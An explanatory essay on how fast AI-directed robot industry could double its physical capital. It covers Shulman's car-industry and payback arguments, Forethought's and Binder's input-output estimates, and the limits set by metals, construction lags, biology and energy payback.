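# Physical capital doubling times and the case for an AI industrial explosion

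## Shulman's argument that robot industry could double in months

Physical capital is the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants, robots and computers that people use to produce things. If that stock grows at a steady rate g per year, it doubles in about 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At 3% growth a year, the doubling time is about 23 years, and at 7% it is about ten. A stock that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year.

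A country could try to grow faster by putting more of its income into factories, but the factories would need workers. Economists often approximate output as capital to the power of one third times labour to the power of two thirds. On that formula, doubling the factories while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, and quadrupling them raises it by 59%. Each new machine has fewer people to run it, and the human population grows by only about 1% a year. If machines could also do the work of people, doubling the machines would double both capital and labour, and therefore output. Growth would then depend on how long a set of equipment takes to produce a second set, until land, minerals or energy ran short.

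Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who then advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that robots and the factories behind them could double in under a year at first, and in months after that. He set out the argument in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* in June 2023, and repeated much of it in 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI able to do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, later gave the prospect its name. The term refers to fast and possibly accelerating growth of physical production once machines can make more machines without human labour.

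### Human hands first

Shulman's argument assumes that AI has already automated AI research and that the world's data centres run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers.

Patel objected that today's robots may lack the dexterity for much physical work. Shulman added that there are also very few of them. Manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and robot hands are the scarcest part, partly because nobody has had the software to control good ones, so nobody makes them in bulk. Shulman's solution is to have people do the manual work. Even in an advanced factory, he argued, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and only part of it moving objects. An AI could do the looking and deciding, and talk an untrained person through the movements using a smartphone and a headset.

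Shulman roughly estimated that if hand movements make up about 10% of work now, moving office staff into manual jobs could multiply the available hands in a rich country about tenfold. He also suggested that good coaching might raise output per worker five or ten times in poorer places, since average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year and skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. He called this second estimate naive because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these people. This caveat is large because workers in poor countries earn less partly for lack of machinery, electricity and transport, which a headset doesn't provide. Forethought later estimated a similar total, about a tenfold rise in physical output from AI-directed labour.

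### Converting the car industry

Humans do the physical work only until there are enough robots to take over, so Shulman needs a way to make many robots quickly. He looked to the car industry, which by his figures builds over 60 million cars a year and has revenue of more than $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions for the entire industrial robot industry. He estimated that if car plants produced the same mass of robots as they now do of cars, they would make a billion human-sized robots a year.

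The arithmetic works by weight. At 1,500 kg each, 60 million cars weigh 90 billion kg, enough for a billion 90 kg robots if the conversion wastes nothing. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd assumed 90 million vehicles, 80 kg robots and the loss of half the capacity in conversion. He got about 840 million robots, which he rounded to a billion. Shulman's car count with Todd's other assumptions gives about 560 million, but a factor of two hardly matters for this purpose.

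The comparison works much less well by value than by weight. Revenue of $2 trillion on 60 million cars is about $33,000 per car, or $22 per kilogram. A humanoid robot that weighs 80 kg and costs $50,000 costs $625 per kilogram, nearly thirty times as much. At that price, the car industry's entire revenue would buy 40 million robots, well short of a billion. Shulman granted that a kilogram of car is worth somewhat less than a kilogram of high-end robot, but replied that most of the wage bill would vanish. That helps, but reaching a billion robots requires making them about as cheaply per kilogram as cars.

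Shulman's precedent is the Second World War, when American industry converted from civilian to military production over several years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, give some support to the speed. Annual output of US fighter planes had been growing 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation and grew 2.8-fold a year during it, and a US car plant today takes six to ten months to refit. The evidence on volume is less favourable. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small fast motor lift a heavy limb, and current world output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. A billion is two thousand times that. Denain and Rivière think that if a huge surge in demand arrived at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million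 humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so their estimate covers the start of Shulman's process without the superhuman managers he assumes.

Tesla has now tried the conversion at one plant. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk ended two car models in January 2026 to free factory space for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. The last of those cars left the line in May, according to Jalopnik's *End Of An Era* (2026), and Musk's long-term goal for the space is a million robots a year. Removing the old line and installing new equipment took about four months, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Output has been slower. Tesla announced on 21 October that production had begun, but *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) noted that the company gave no production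 figure and that Musk expects deliveries to outside firms only around the end of 2027. Optimus has some 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build it. Tesla's managers call the hand the hardest piece of hardware, and Shulman had also singled it out in 2023.

### Why payback is not doubling

To estimate how fast robots could multiply once they exist, Shulman began with payback time, the time a piece of equipment takes to produce output worth its full cost.

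In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considered a $30,000 graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, and assumed it could do work for which people now earn $100 an hour. It would pay for itself in 300 hours, less than two weeks of continuous running. For robots, he used a factory worker's wage of $50,000 a year. A machine that works all 168 hours of the week, instead of a person's 40, does about four times as much work, worth $210,000 a year, and more if it matches the best workers. If the machine costs $50,000, it pays for itself in a few months. The wages and prices are rough estimates from the present economy. Shulman also assumed that one chip can do the work of one professional and that one well-controlled robot can match a factory worker hour for hour.

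Patel remarked that this was a financial return, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would diverge from it. One reason is that wages reflect scarcity. Once there are billions of robots, an hour of robot work will sell for much less than it does now, although the robot will still lift and weld as much. Doubling depends on whether the robots, chips and factories together can make another complete set of themselves.

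The other reason is amortisation, the practice of spreading the cost of a factory over the years of its use. If a $100 million factory makes 1,000 robots a year for ten years, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each robot. But if the whole industrial system is to double in one year, a new factory has to be paid for out of that year's production, which adds $100,000 to the cost of each of the 1,000 robots. The factory keeps working afterwards, but the next doubling needs twice as many new factories. Shulman estimated that a one-year doubling would raise capital costs about tenfold. Forethought's general rule is to multiply the factory part of the cost by the amortisation period divided by the doubling time, so with a ten-year amortisation period, that part rises tenfold for a one-year doubling and fivefold for a two-year doubling.

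The correction applies only to the part of the price that pays for plant, so its effect on the total varies by industry. Shulman's real-world example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, which had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Adding the full value of that plant to one year's revenue gives $170 billion, about 2.4 times the revenue alone. (Companies usually record old machinery at less than its replacement cost, so the true multiple may be higher.) If the price of the $30,000 chip rose by the same proportion, the chip would still earn back its cost in about 720 hours, or a month. Chips therefore have a wide margin, much wider than robots do.

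### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a robot costs $50,000 and does work worth $250,000 a year. Of the $50,000, $10,000 is the robot's share of the cost of a factory, spread over ten years, and $40,000 is everything else. The simple payback period is 50/250 of a year, or 2.4 months.

Now let the robots pay for new factories as well. Call the doubling time T, in years, and count money in thousands of dollars. In T years one robot produces 250T. In the same period it must cover the 40 of other costs for a second robot, and also the factory capacity to build it. Capacity for one robot a year costs 100, which is ten years of use at 10 a year. A plant that has T years to make the robot needs only 1/T of that annual capacity, at a cost of 100/T. So 250T = 40 + 100/T, or

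T = (40 + 100/T)/250.

The solution is T ≈ 0.72 years (about 8.6 months), more than three times the simple payback. At that speed, the factory charge rises from $10,000 to about $139,000 per robot, over three quarters of the total.

Small changes in the inputs move the answer a good deal:

| Change to the example | Simple payback (months) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 8.6 |
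| Robot does half as much work | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Factory use is $25,000 of the $50,000 | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| All costs fall by half | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| All costs fall tenfold | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Only the non-factory costs fall tenfold | 0.7 | 7.7 |

Faster doubling raises the cost of factories per robot, so the doubling time falls roughly with the square root of factory cost. Cheaper motors and materials barely shorten it. Cutting the doubling time from eight or nine months to two or three also requires factories to become about ten times cheaper.

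### The cost cuts that give "months"

Shulman expects production costs to fall. He argues that mass production, better designs and the removal of payments for human labour could cut them tenfold or more, so that a $50,000 robot might cost $5,000 to make under present conditions. He judged that savings of this size would offset the higher capital charge and bring the doubling time below a year, and then to months as the industry grew. He assumed these savings rather than calculating them item by item, and the step from "about a year" to "months" depends on them more than on anything else in the argument.

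This assumption has some support, because unit costs tend to fall as cumulative production grows, a pattern called an experience curve. Todd assumed a 20% fall for each doubling of production, the figure for solar energy, and found that a thousandfold expansion would cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. Other industries in his range run from 5% to 40%, though, and at 5% the same expansion would cut the cost by only 40%. The savings also come after the expansion that produces them, so the first few doublings would have to happen at closer to today's costs. The evidence is also about the price of the product, and the factory may not get cheaper at the same rate, although factories are made of machines and construction work, and cheaper labour should lower the cost of both.

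Labor costs do not fall to zero either. Shulman noted that building a robot still takes robot time, and the AI that directs the work needs chips and power. In January 2025, Todd thought the AI for one robot might at first cost as much as $10 an hour. In the example, that is $88,000 a year, about a third of the value of the robot's output, and it lengthens the doubling time from 8.6 months to 11. He expected the cost to become negligible within six years as algorithms improved.

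The $40,000 of other costs poses a harder problem because it includes capital costs. Steel, motors and electricity come from mines, plants and power stations whose owners also spread their costs over decades, so the price of each input includes a small capital cost that a fast doubling would multiply. Shulman's robot calculation does not trace these costs through the supply chain. Later estimates start from industrial accounts for this reason, and Forethought's gives an initial doubling time of around a year.

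Shulman calculated his doubling time of months from robot costs and used biology to show that physics permits much faster replication. In the 2023 conversation, he gave the figure first, then mentioned that some cyanobacteria can double in a day, and said he had confined himself to robotics as engineers now understand it. The 80,000 Hours interview covers biology first, which can give the impression that he derived the figure from algae and fruit flies. But when its host, Rob Wiblin, asked how he would benchmark a whole economy, Shulman went back to the prices of chips and robots. Wiblin also pointed out that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly. That is a fair reason to doubt the comparison with nature, but it doesn't affect the calculation from robot costs.

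## What industrial data say about the doubling time

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar based one of the two estimates in Forethought's May 2025 note on the value of existing factories and what they produce in a year, rather than on one robot and its price. Both estimates concern the first doublings of a robot workforce, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct the robots. Davidson and Hadshar called the note rough and said they had limited confidence in its methods.

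### Forethought's two estimates

US manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022. Their value added, which is sales minus the materials and services they bought, was about $2.6 trillion. Dividing the capital by the value added gives 2.1 years, the time in which the factories produce goods worth as much as themselves. (The note prints both sums in billions, and its summary table has the ratio upside down, but its answer of about two years is correct.)

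That figure applies if the new equipment stands idle until the second set is complete. If each new machine starts work at once, capital grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in 0.69/0.48, or about 1.4 years. With depreciation of 8% a year, growth would drop to 0.40 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar made different adjustments. The ratio treats all value added as available for new equipment, although human labour is roughly half the cost of making equipment and robots would also cost money. They expected round-the-clock operation to more than offset these costs. They then assumed that superhuman AI management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brought their estimate to a year or less. The management gain is the least certain adjustment, and without it their estimate stays near two years.

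The other estimate starts from payback time, as Shulman's did, but uses different figures. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, six times a manual worker's wage, would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthened this to between one and two years, partly to allow for amortisation and partly because a factory that normally takes one to two years to build would have to be built in weeks. They then assumed that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, which AI could do almost for free, and again got an estimate of a year or less. They gave this method less weight than the manufacturing ratio.

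The note is inconsistent about the initial doubling time, which it gives as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Both methods also leave out much of the supply chain. Value added excludes the steel and electricity that factories buy, and the $5.4 trillion excludes power stations and the mines that supply steelworks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Damon Binder and a colleague for suggesting the manufacturing ratio. Binder has since done the calculation for the whole economy, so the two results are not fully independent.

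### Input-output tables and the Von Neumann growth rate

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used input-output tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). These tables are the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder's essay for a general audience, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

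The calculation balances what each industry produces against what the others need from it:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output in dollars, and I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. A gives the goods used up per dollar of output, such as the dollars of steel in each dollar of cars. D gives the equipment and buildings that must be replaced each year per dollar of output. The left side is the output that remains after running costs and wear. B gives the stock of each kind of equipment and building an industry needs per dollar of annual output, so gBx is the new capital required for every industry to grow at the rate g. Household consumption and exports are set to zero.

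Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate, and that rate is also the fastest the economy can sustain. Economists call this rate the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

Consider an economy that makes only machines and generators, uses up no materials and suffers no wear, so that A and D are zero. Let

B = [[0.5, 0.4], [0.5, 0.9]].

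The first column means that producing $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of machines and $0.50 of generators. The second means that producing $1 of generators a year takes $0.40 of machines and $0.90 of generators. With A and D at zero, the balance becomes x = gBx, so 1/g is the larger eigenvalue of B, which is 1.19. So g is about 0.84 a year, and the economy doubles in ten months.

The corresponding mix is $172 of generators for every $100 of machines. An economy that made $100 of each could expand its stock of machines at a rate of 1.11 a year but its stock of generators at only 0.71, so a shortage of generators would limit overall growth. The example also shows why looking at one industry alone can mislead. Machine makers hold $1 of capital per dollar of output, which suggests a growth rate of 1.0, but they depend on generator makers, who need $1.30 of capital per dollar of output.

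### Binder's results for the US economy

The real calculation covers 398 industries in the 2017 US tables, the latest available at this level of detail. Binder combined these tables with official data on each industry's capital and how fast it wears out, and added public roads, water systems and power utilities. He then added two industries to replace human labour. One makes robot bodies at $30,000 each, and each body does the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres, where each eight-chip server requires $425,000 of capital and replaces about 130 workers.

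The results depend heavily on how many hours the plants run. Binder used a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers estimate how much they could produce in a national emergency, working around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. He also calculated a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in months in brackets.

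| Added step by step | Current hours | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (13.6) | 0.85 (9.8) | 1.38 (6.0) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (14.9) | 0.79 (10.5) | 1.26 (6.6) |
| Twice as much capital for mining | 0.51 (16.3) | 0.70 (11.9) | 1.20 (6.9) |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (18.5) | 0.59 (14.1) | 0.95 (8.8) |

With everything included, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about nine months if the plants never stop. All of these figures assume that people consume nothing and that industry already has the ideal mix. In that mix, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and primary metals nearly 7% instead of 0.6%.

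Paying for robots and data centres reduces the growth rate only a little, because they would make up just 1.4% and 0.5% of output. On Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in their cost at emergency utilisation would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthen the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18, before mining and lags, though he writes in his essay that such an increase would not matter significantly. Computing could quite possibly cost ten times more than he assumes, because he relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of how much computation matches a human brain, and its plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. The economy would still grow very fast, but the price of machine labour is one of the larger uncertainties in the calculation.

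The result is not peculiar to American industry. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using current running hours and coarser tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he found unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 years and one year. The United States rate is 0.54, equal to the average. China is missing because Binder found no reliable data for it.

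### Metal depletion

Rapid growth uses up the best ores first. If the metal content of the rock falls by half, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, and needs roughly twice the equipment.

Copper is the most important case. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock with today's methods would take about another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that this would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to 0.37% and raise the capital needed per tonne 1.4-fold. For an economy five times as large, the grade would fall to 0.25% and the capital needed per tonne would double.

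Binder's figure for a tenfold economy, a 3.3-fold increase, is harder to accept. Such an economy would need about 7 billion more tonnes of copper if it used the metal as today's economy does, and geologists put total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the copper atoms are also bound inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, the economy would grow tenfold in about four years. Binder says the extrapolation probably breaks down at this point.

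Industry would have to replace copper, mostly with aluminium, which is abundant. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section but is a third as dense, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Iron matters more for building machines and poses little difficulty. Binder expects iron mines to need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, even at ten times today's extraction.

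Raising the capital needed for mining barely affects the growth rate because metal mining is a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Binder estimates that depletion of all metals would realistically lower it by about 0.02.

Most of the fall from 0.79 to 0.70 in the table comes from oil and gas. Binder intends the doubled mining capital to also cover the switch away from fossil fuels. This looks too optimistic, because his own figures for an economy powered entirely by nuclear plants or by solar panels with batteries are 0.45 to 0.50, even before lags.

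### Construction lags

A factory produces nothing while it is being built. At ordinary interest rates, this delay adds modestly to its cost, but in an economy that doubles every year, materials tied up in construction for two years could have multiplied fourfold elsewhere.

In an economy with a single good, let k be the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces per year, and L the lag before that new capital starts work. The capital that starts work today was made L years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

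g = k·exp(−gL).

If k = 1 and there is no lag, the stock doubles in 8.3 months. With a lag of half a year, g falls to 0.70 and the doubling time rises to 11.8 months. If better machines raise k to 2, the doubling time halves without a lag, but with the half-year lag it only falls from 11.8 months to 7.3. The faster the economy grows, the more the lag matters and the less it helps to have more productive machines.

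Binder assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla's Shanghai plant was built in 168 days. If the average lags were two years for structures and six months for equipment, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, not counting the extra cost of mining, and the economy would still double in 18 months.

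### Production designed for robots

All these estimates assume the methods of 2017, with robots replacing the workers. Later in the series, Binder let the methods change, using only existing or older technology, and estimated a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The change he trusts most is to stop building and buying things a business needs only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs, canteens and payroll departments. Combined with faster construction, this raises the growth rate to 0.88, which gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Getting below eight months requires changes he trusts less.

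One is to make equipment cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billion-fold over those 30 years, so the machine's later years add almost nothing to its value, and a cheaper, shorter-lived machine is better. It is unclear how far engineers could take this. For his higher estimates, Binder used limits that the AI model Claude proposed for each type of equipment, and he notes that no measurements support them.

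Older production methods offer another way to speed up growth. Since 1947, American firms have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per dollar of output. Binder found that the economy's free-labour growth rate more than halved over those seven decades. If robots supply labour at about 8% of today's wages, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

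Binder estimated the effect by having a computer choose the cheapest method for each product from US tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across time. He got a rate of 1.12, or a doubling time of about seven and a half months, when he used only goods comparable in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removed the costs of human presence. The rate rose to between 1.69 and 1.84, or a doubling time of four and a half to five months, when he also included the less reliable comparisons and assumed better management and less durable equipment. He did not recalculate resource depletion for these methods. The slower half of his range therefore has much better support than the faster half.

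### How the data bias the result

The tables record dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities. If generators in the two-industry example cost twice as much, B becomes [[0.5, 0.2], [1.0, 0.9]], but the growth rate is still 0.84. Prices distort the result only when buyers pay different prices for the same good, or when one category covers different goods. "Machinery", for example, includes both simple pumps and precision machine tools. These distortions could make the calculated growth rate too high or too low.

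Broad categories lower the estimated growth rate when they average fast-growing industries with slow ones. Binder's free-labour rate for the United States is 0.61 with 398 industries but 0.54 with 45. Broad categories can also raise the estimate by hiding a specialised product that is hard to make in larger quantities. Binder's capital data are coarser than his purchase data and cover only about 70 industry groups, so a chip factory counts as no more capital-intensive than electronics manufacturing in general.

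Binder's method of valuing capital probably makes his growth rate too high. Official statistics subtract depreciation, so an old machine may be valued at half its original price while still producing almost as much as a new one. In a fast-growing economy, nearly all the equipment is new and costs the full price. If existing equipment is valued at 60% of its original cost but works as well as new, the economy needs two thirds more capital than B indicates. Binder also assumes that machines don't wear out faster when they run longer. Dropping that assumption lowers the free-labour rate by about 0.025 at emergency utilisation and by 0.09 at 168 hours a week. But official depreciation also includes obsolescence, which would not occur if technology stood still, and this biases his estimate downward.

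Keeping the methods of 2017 also lowers the estimate, since firms chose them for human workers at human wages. But keeping them also means assuming that industries can expand enormously without running into worse sites, scarcer suppliers or start-up problems. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, whereas in Binder's economy machinery would have to take up 16 times its current share of output.

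## How short the doubling time could become

Binder's range of four to eight months relies on production methods that industry has already used at scale. Better technology could shorten it, and experience curves, biology and the energy needed to build power supplies each give some idea of by how much.

### Acceleration from experience

If equipment gets easier to make as more of it exists, the growth rate itself rises. Forethought expects the robot stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

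Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first ones last a year each.

| Time since start (years) | Doubling time (months) | Stock at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 12 | 8 times |
| 3 to 4.5 | 6 | 64 times |
| 4.5 to 5.25 | 3 | 512 times |
| 5.25 to 5.63 | 1.5 | 4,096 times |

The periods add up to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + ..., which approaches six years. Mathematically, the stock would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to stop the process earlier. With one doubling per step, this would happen after two years, and with five, after ten. If costs fall smoothly instead of in jumps, it would happen after about 4.3 years in the three-doubling case.

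The range of one to five doublings is a judgement based on other industries, because Forethought found no trustworthy data on robots. The one robot figure it lists, a single doubling of production for each halving of cost, comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not publish the raw data. Chemical products need one to ten doublings to halve their cost, energy technologies two to ten, and the economy as a whole about three. Todd's figure for solar energy, a 20% fall in cost per doubling, also implies about three. The slowest industries in his range, where cost falls 5% per doubling, need more than 13, which would put the end date 27 years away.

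Forethought also assumes that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate. In the earlier example of a $50,000 robot, halving every cost shortened the doubling time only from 8.6 months to 5.9. Halving the doubling time to 4.3 months would also require each factory to produce twice as many robots a year.

Forethought then extrapolated the trend until energy ran short. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. A twentieth of that could run 10^14 humanoid robots at 100 watts each, roughly what a human body uses. Manufacturers had built fewer than 10^5 humanoids, so production could grow by nine factors of ten. If the doubling time fell tenfold for every five factors of ten in production, it would drop from a year to a few days. If it fell tenfold for every three, it would drop to about nine hours, and if it fell tenfold for every one, to a thirtieth of a second. No factory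 could build a robot in a thirtieth of a second, so the trend must break down before then.

Forethought acknowledges that one slowly improving input could halt the fall in doubling times early. Suppose a tenth of the cost of new equipment goes on things that never get cheaper. However cheap the rest becomes, the total cost can't fall by more than a factor of ten, so a doubling time that started at one year would stay above five weeks. Materials such as steel are plausible examples of slowly improving inputs, because the world has already made so much of them that doubling cumulative production takes an enormous expansion.

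### What organisms show

Biology offers examples of fast replication that don't depend on extrapolating prices. Shulman told Patel that some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes when they have plenty of food. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day, and the fastest strains take a few hours. A fruit fly egg becomes an adult in a week at 29°C, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so a well-fed population could double in one to two days. Rats, Forethought's more cautious example, take about six weeks.

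These rates prove that complicated, self-copying systems, even ones with brains, can physically double in days, but not that an industrial economy could. Bacteria and flies feed on material that other organisms have already made, and somebody has to keep them warm and fed. Shulman pointed out that the equipment for doing this may reproduce more slowly than the organisms do. An industrial economy also has to do things that no organism does, such as smelting steel and carrying electricity across a continent.

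Brains are also a poor substitute for chips. A new chip can immediately run the same software as every other chip, but nobody can copy a trained AI into a brain, because each brain grows its own random pattern of connections and has no port for loading data. Shulman thought growing computers as efficiently as animals grow brains would be very powerful, but only if engineers could solve this problem.

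Forethought treats days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot replication. Critics have objected that the biological figures are a lower bound on the achievable speed, since evolution was not a search for the fastest replicator and a designed machine might replicate faster. They are right that an example of a fast system can't rule out a faster one. But organisms don't have to produce motors, furnaces and chips, and a system that does could replicate more slowly than a fruit fly even if its designers made no mistakes.

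### Smaller machines

Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed. Their trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10^-15 kg, about seven months for something that weighs 1 kg, and ten years for 100 tonnes. NASA's design from the early 1980s for a 100-tonne self-copying factory on the Moon had a replication time of one year, ten times faster than the line. Freitas and Merkle said that researchers had yet to establish whether the biological rule holds for machines.

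There is also a mechanical reason to expect small machines to replicate quickly. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but the part is a fifth as long, the cut takes a fifth of the time. Replication time would then be proportional to length, and so to the cube root of mass.

Carl Feynman (2024), in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, used this effect to design a metal box about a metre across. It weighs 50 kg and holds a two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at a fifth of normal size. He estimated that a human machinist would need about a year to build a full-sized machine shop. Scaling down makes the work five times faster and running all day makes it four times faster, but he allowed for a clumsy robot that takes twice as long. The result is

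1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years,

or about five weeks. The first boxes would make only small parts. He proposed letting them multiply at the small scale and then having them build larger versions.

The five weeks cover only metalworking and assembly. Steel comes from outside, as does a "starter pack" of about 1 kg per machine, which contains the electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and everything else that isn't steel. Commenters replied that he had underestimated the difficulty and that most of the effort in an industrial economy goes into things like the starter pack. That objection is strong because his plan for a billion machines needs a billion starter packs from ordinary industry, and he did not estimate that industry's doubling time. Some processes are also hard to scale down. A small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so he guessed that a steel mill must handle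 at least a cubic metre at a time.

The same reasoning, taken to its extreme, leads to nanotechnology, which here means machines that build objects from individual atoms or molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposal by the physicist Richard Feynman in 1959 to reach that scale through a hierarchy of machine shops, each making a smaller one. The engineer Eric Drexler later developed the idea of artificial molecular machinery. Freitas and Merkle suggested that such replicators might copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. Twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, would then take under six hours. (They print 200,000 seconds, or about 2.5 days, which is ten times too long for their own replication time.)

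Nobody has built such a replicator. Freitas and Merkle's molecular design would be at least a thousand times slower than an organism of its size, though still faster than ordinary industrial machinery. A replicator made of Lego bricks has worked in the laboratory and was fast for its size, but it is a simple device assembled from ready-made parts. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, self-replicating machines "remain poorly characterized as a field of engineering". Shulman expected technology to surpass biology in some important ways, but he left nanotechnology out of his estimate of a months-long doubling time because experts dispute whether the chemistry is practical.

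Small machines also need a power supply that grows as fast as they do. Carl Feynman's box draws 3 kilowatts. Over five weeks, that is about 180 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of new machine, compared with about 13 MJ to make a kilogram of steel.

### The energy limit

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as people used to build it. Suppose a solar array takes 100 MJ to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more arrays, it can pay for a tenth of an array each day. The growth rate therefore can't exceed 0.1 per day. In general,

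g ≤ 1/(energy payback time),

and the shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week in this example. Any energy that goes to other uses makes growth slower.

Large silicon solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. An economy that depended on them for energy could not double in less than 8.3 months, however good its robots were, which is a serious objection to forecasts of doubling in weeks.

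Fossil fuels avoid the problem at first. In Binder's US tables, with robot labour and no spending on human workplaces, oil and gas extraction and power generation each recoup their own inputs in about 30 to 40 days. Ignoring construction delays, the whole economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. But Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, and he sees their effect on the climate as the real limit. Industry can also turn coal or gas into oil, as a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* noted. Firms already do this commercially, but they would have to expand it greatly, and it would not reduce emissions.

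If the economy replaced fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar plants, the power sector's payback time would rise to 1.57 years and overall growth would drop to 0.48 a year. At that rate the economy would double in 17 months, not counting construction delays. Binder's essay puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

### A solar system built to last one year

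In the fourth part of the series, Binder asked how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build, if engineers designed it for rapid growth. Better chemistry would help only moderately, because the best plants already make iron and aluminium with about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. The larger saving comes from using much less material. A conventional panel carries glass and metal to survive outdoors for 25 years, while Binder's design only has to last one year.

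His panel is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, generate the current. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ. In a sunny place, that square metre delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in little more than a day, counting only the film.

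A system with overnight storage and a 1,000 km power line takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Cables, converters and transmission account for nearly two thirds of that energy. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust, account for about a fifth. If every material needed only its thermodynamic minimum of energy, the time would fall to 3.4 days.

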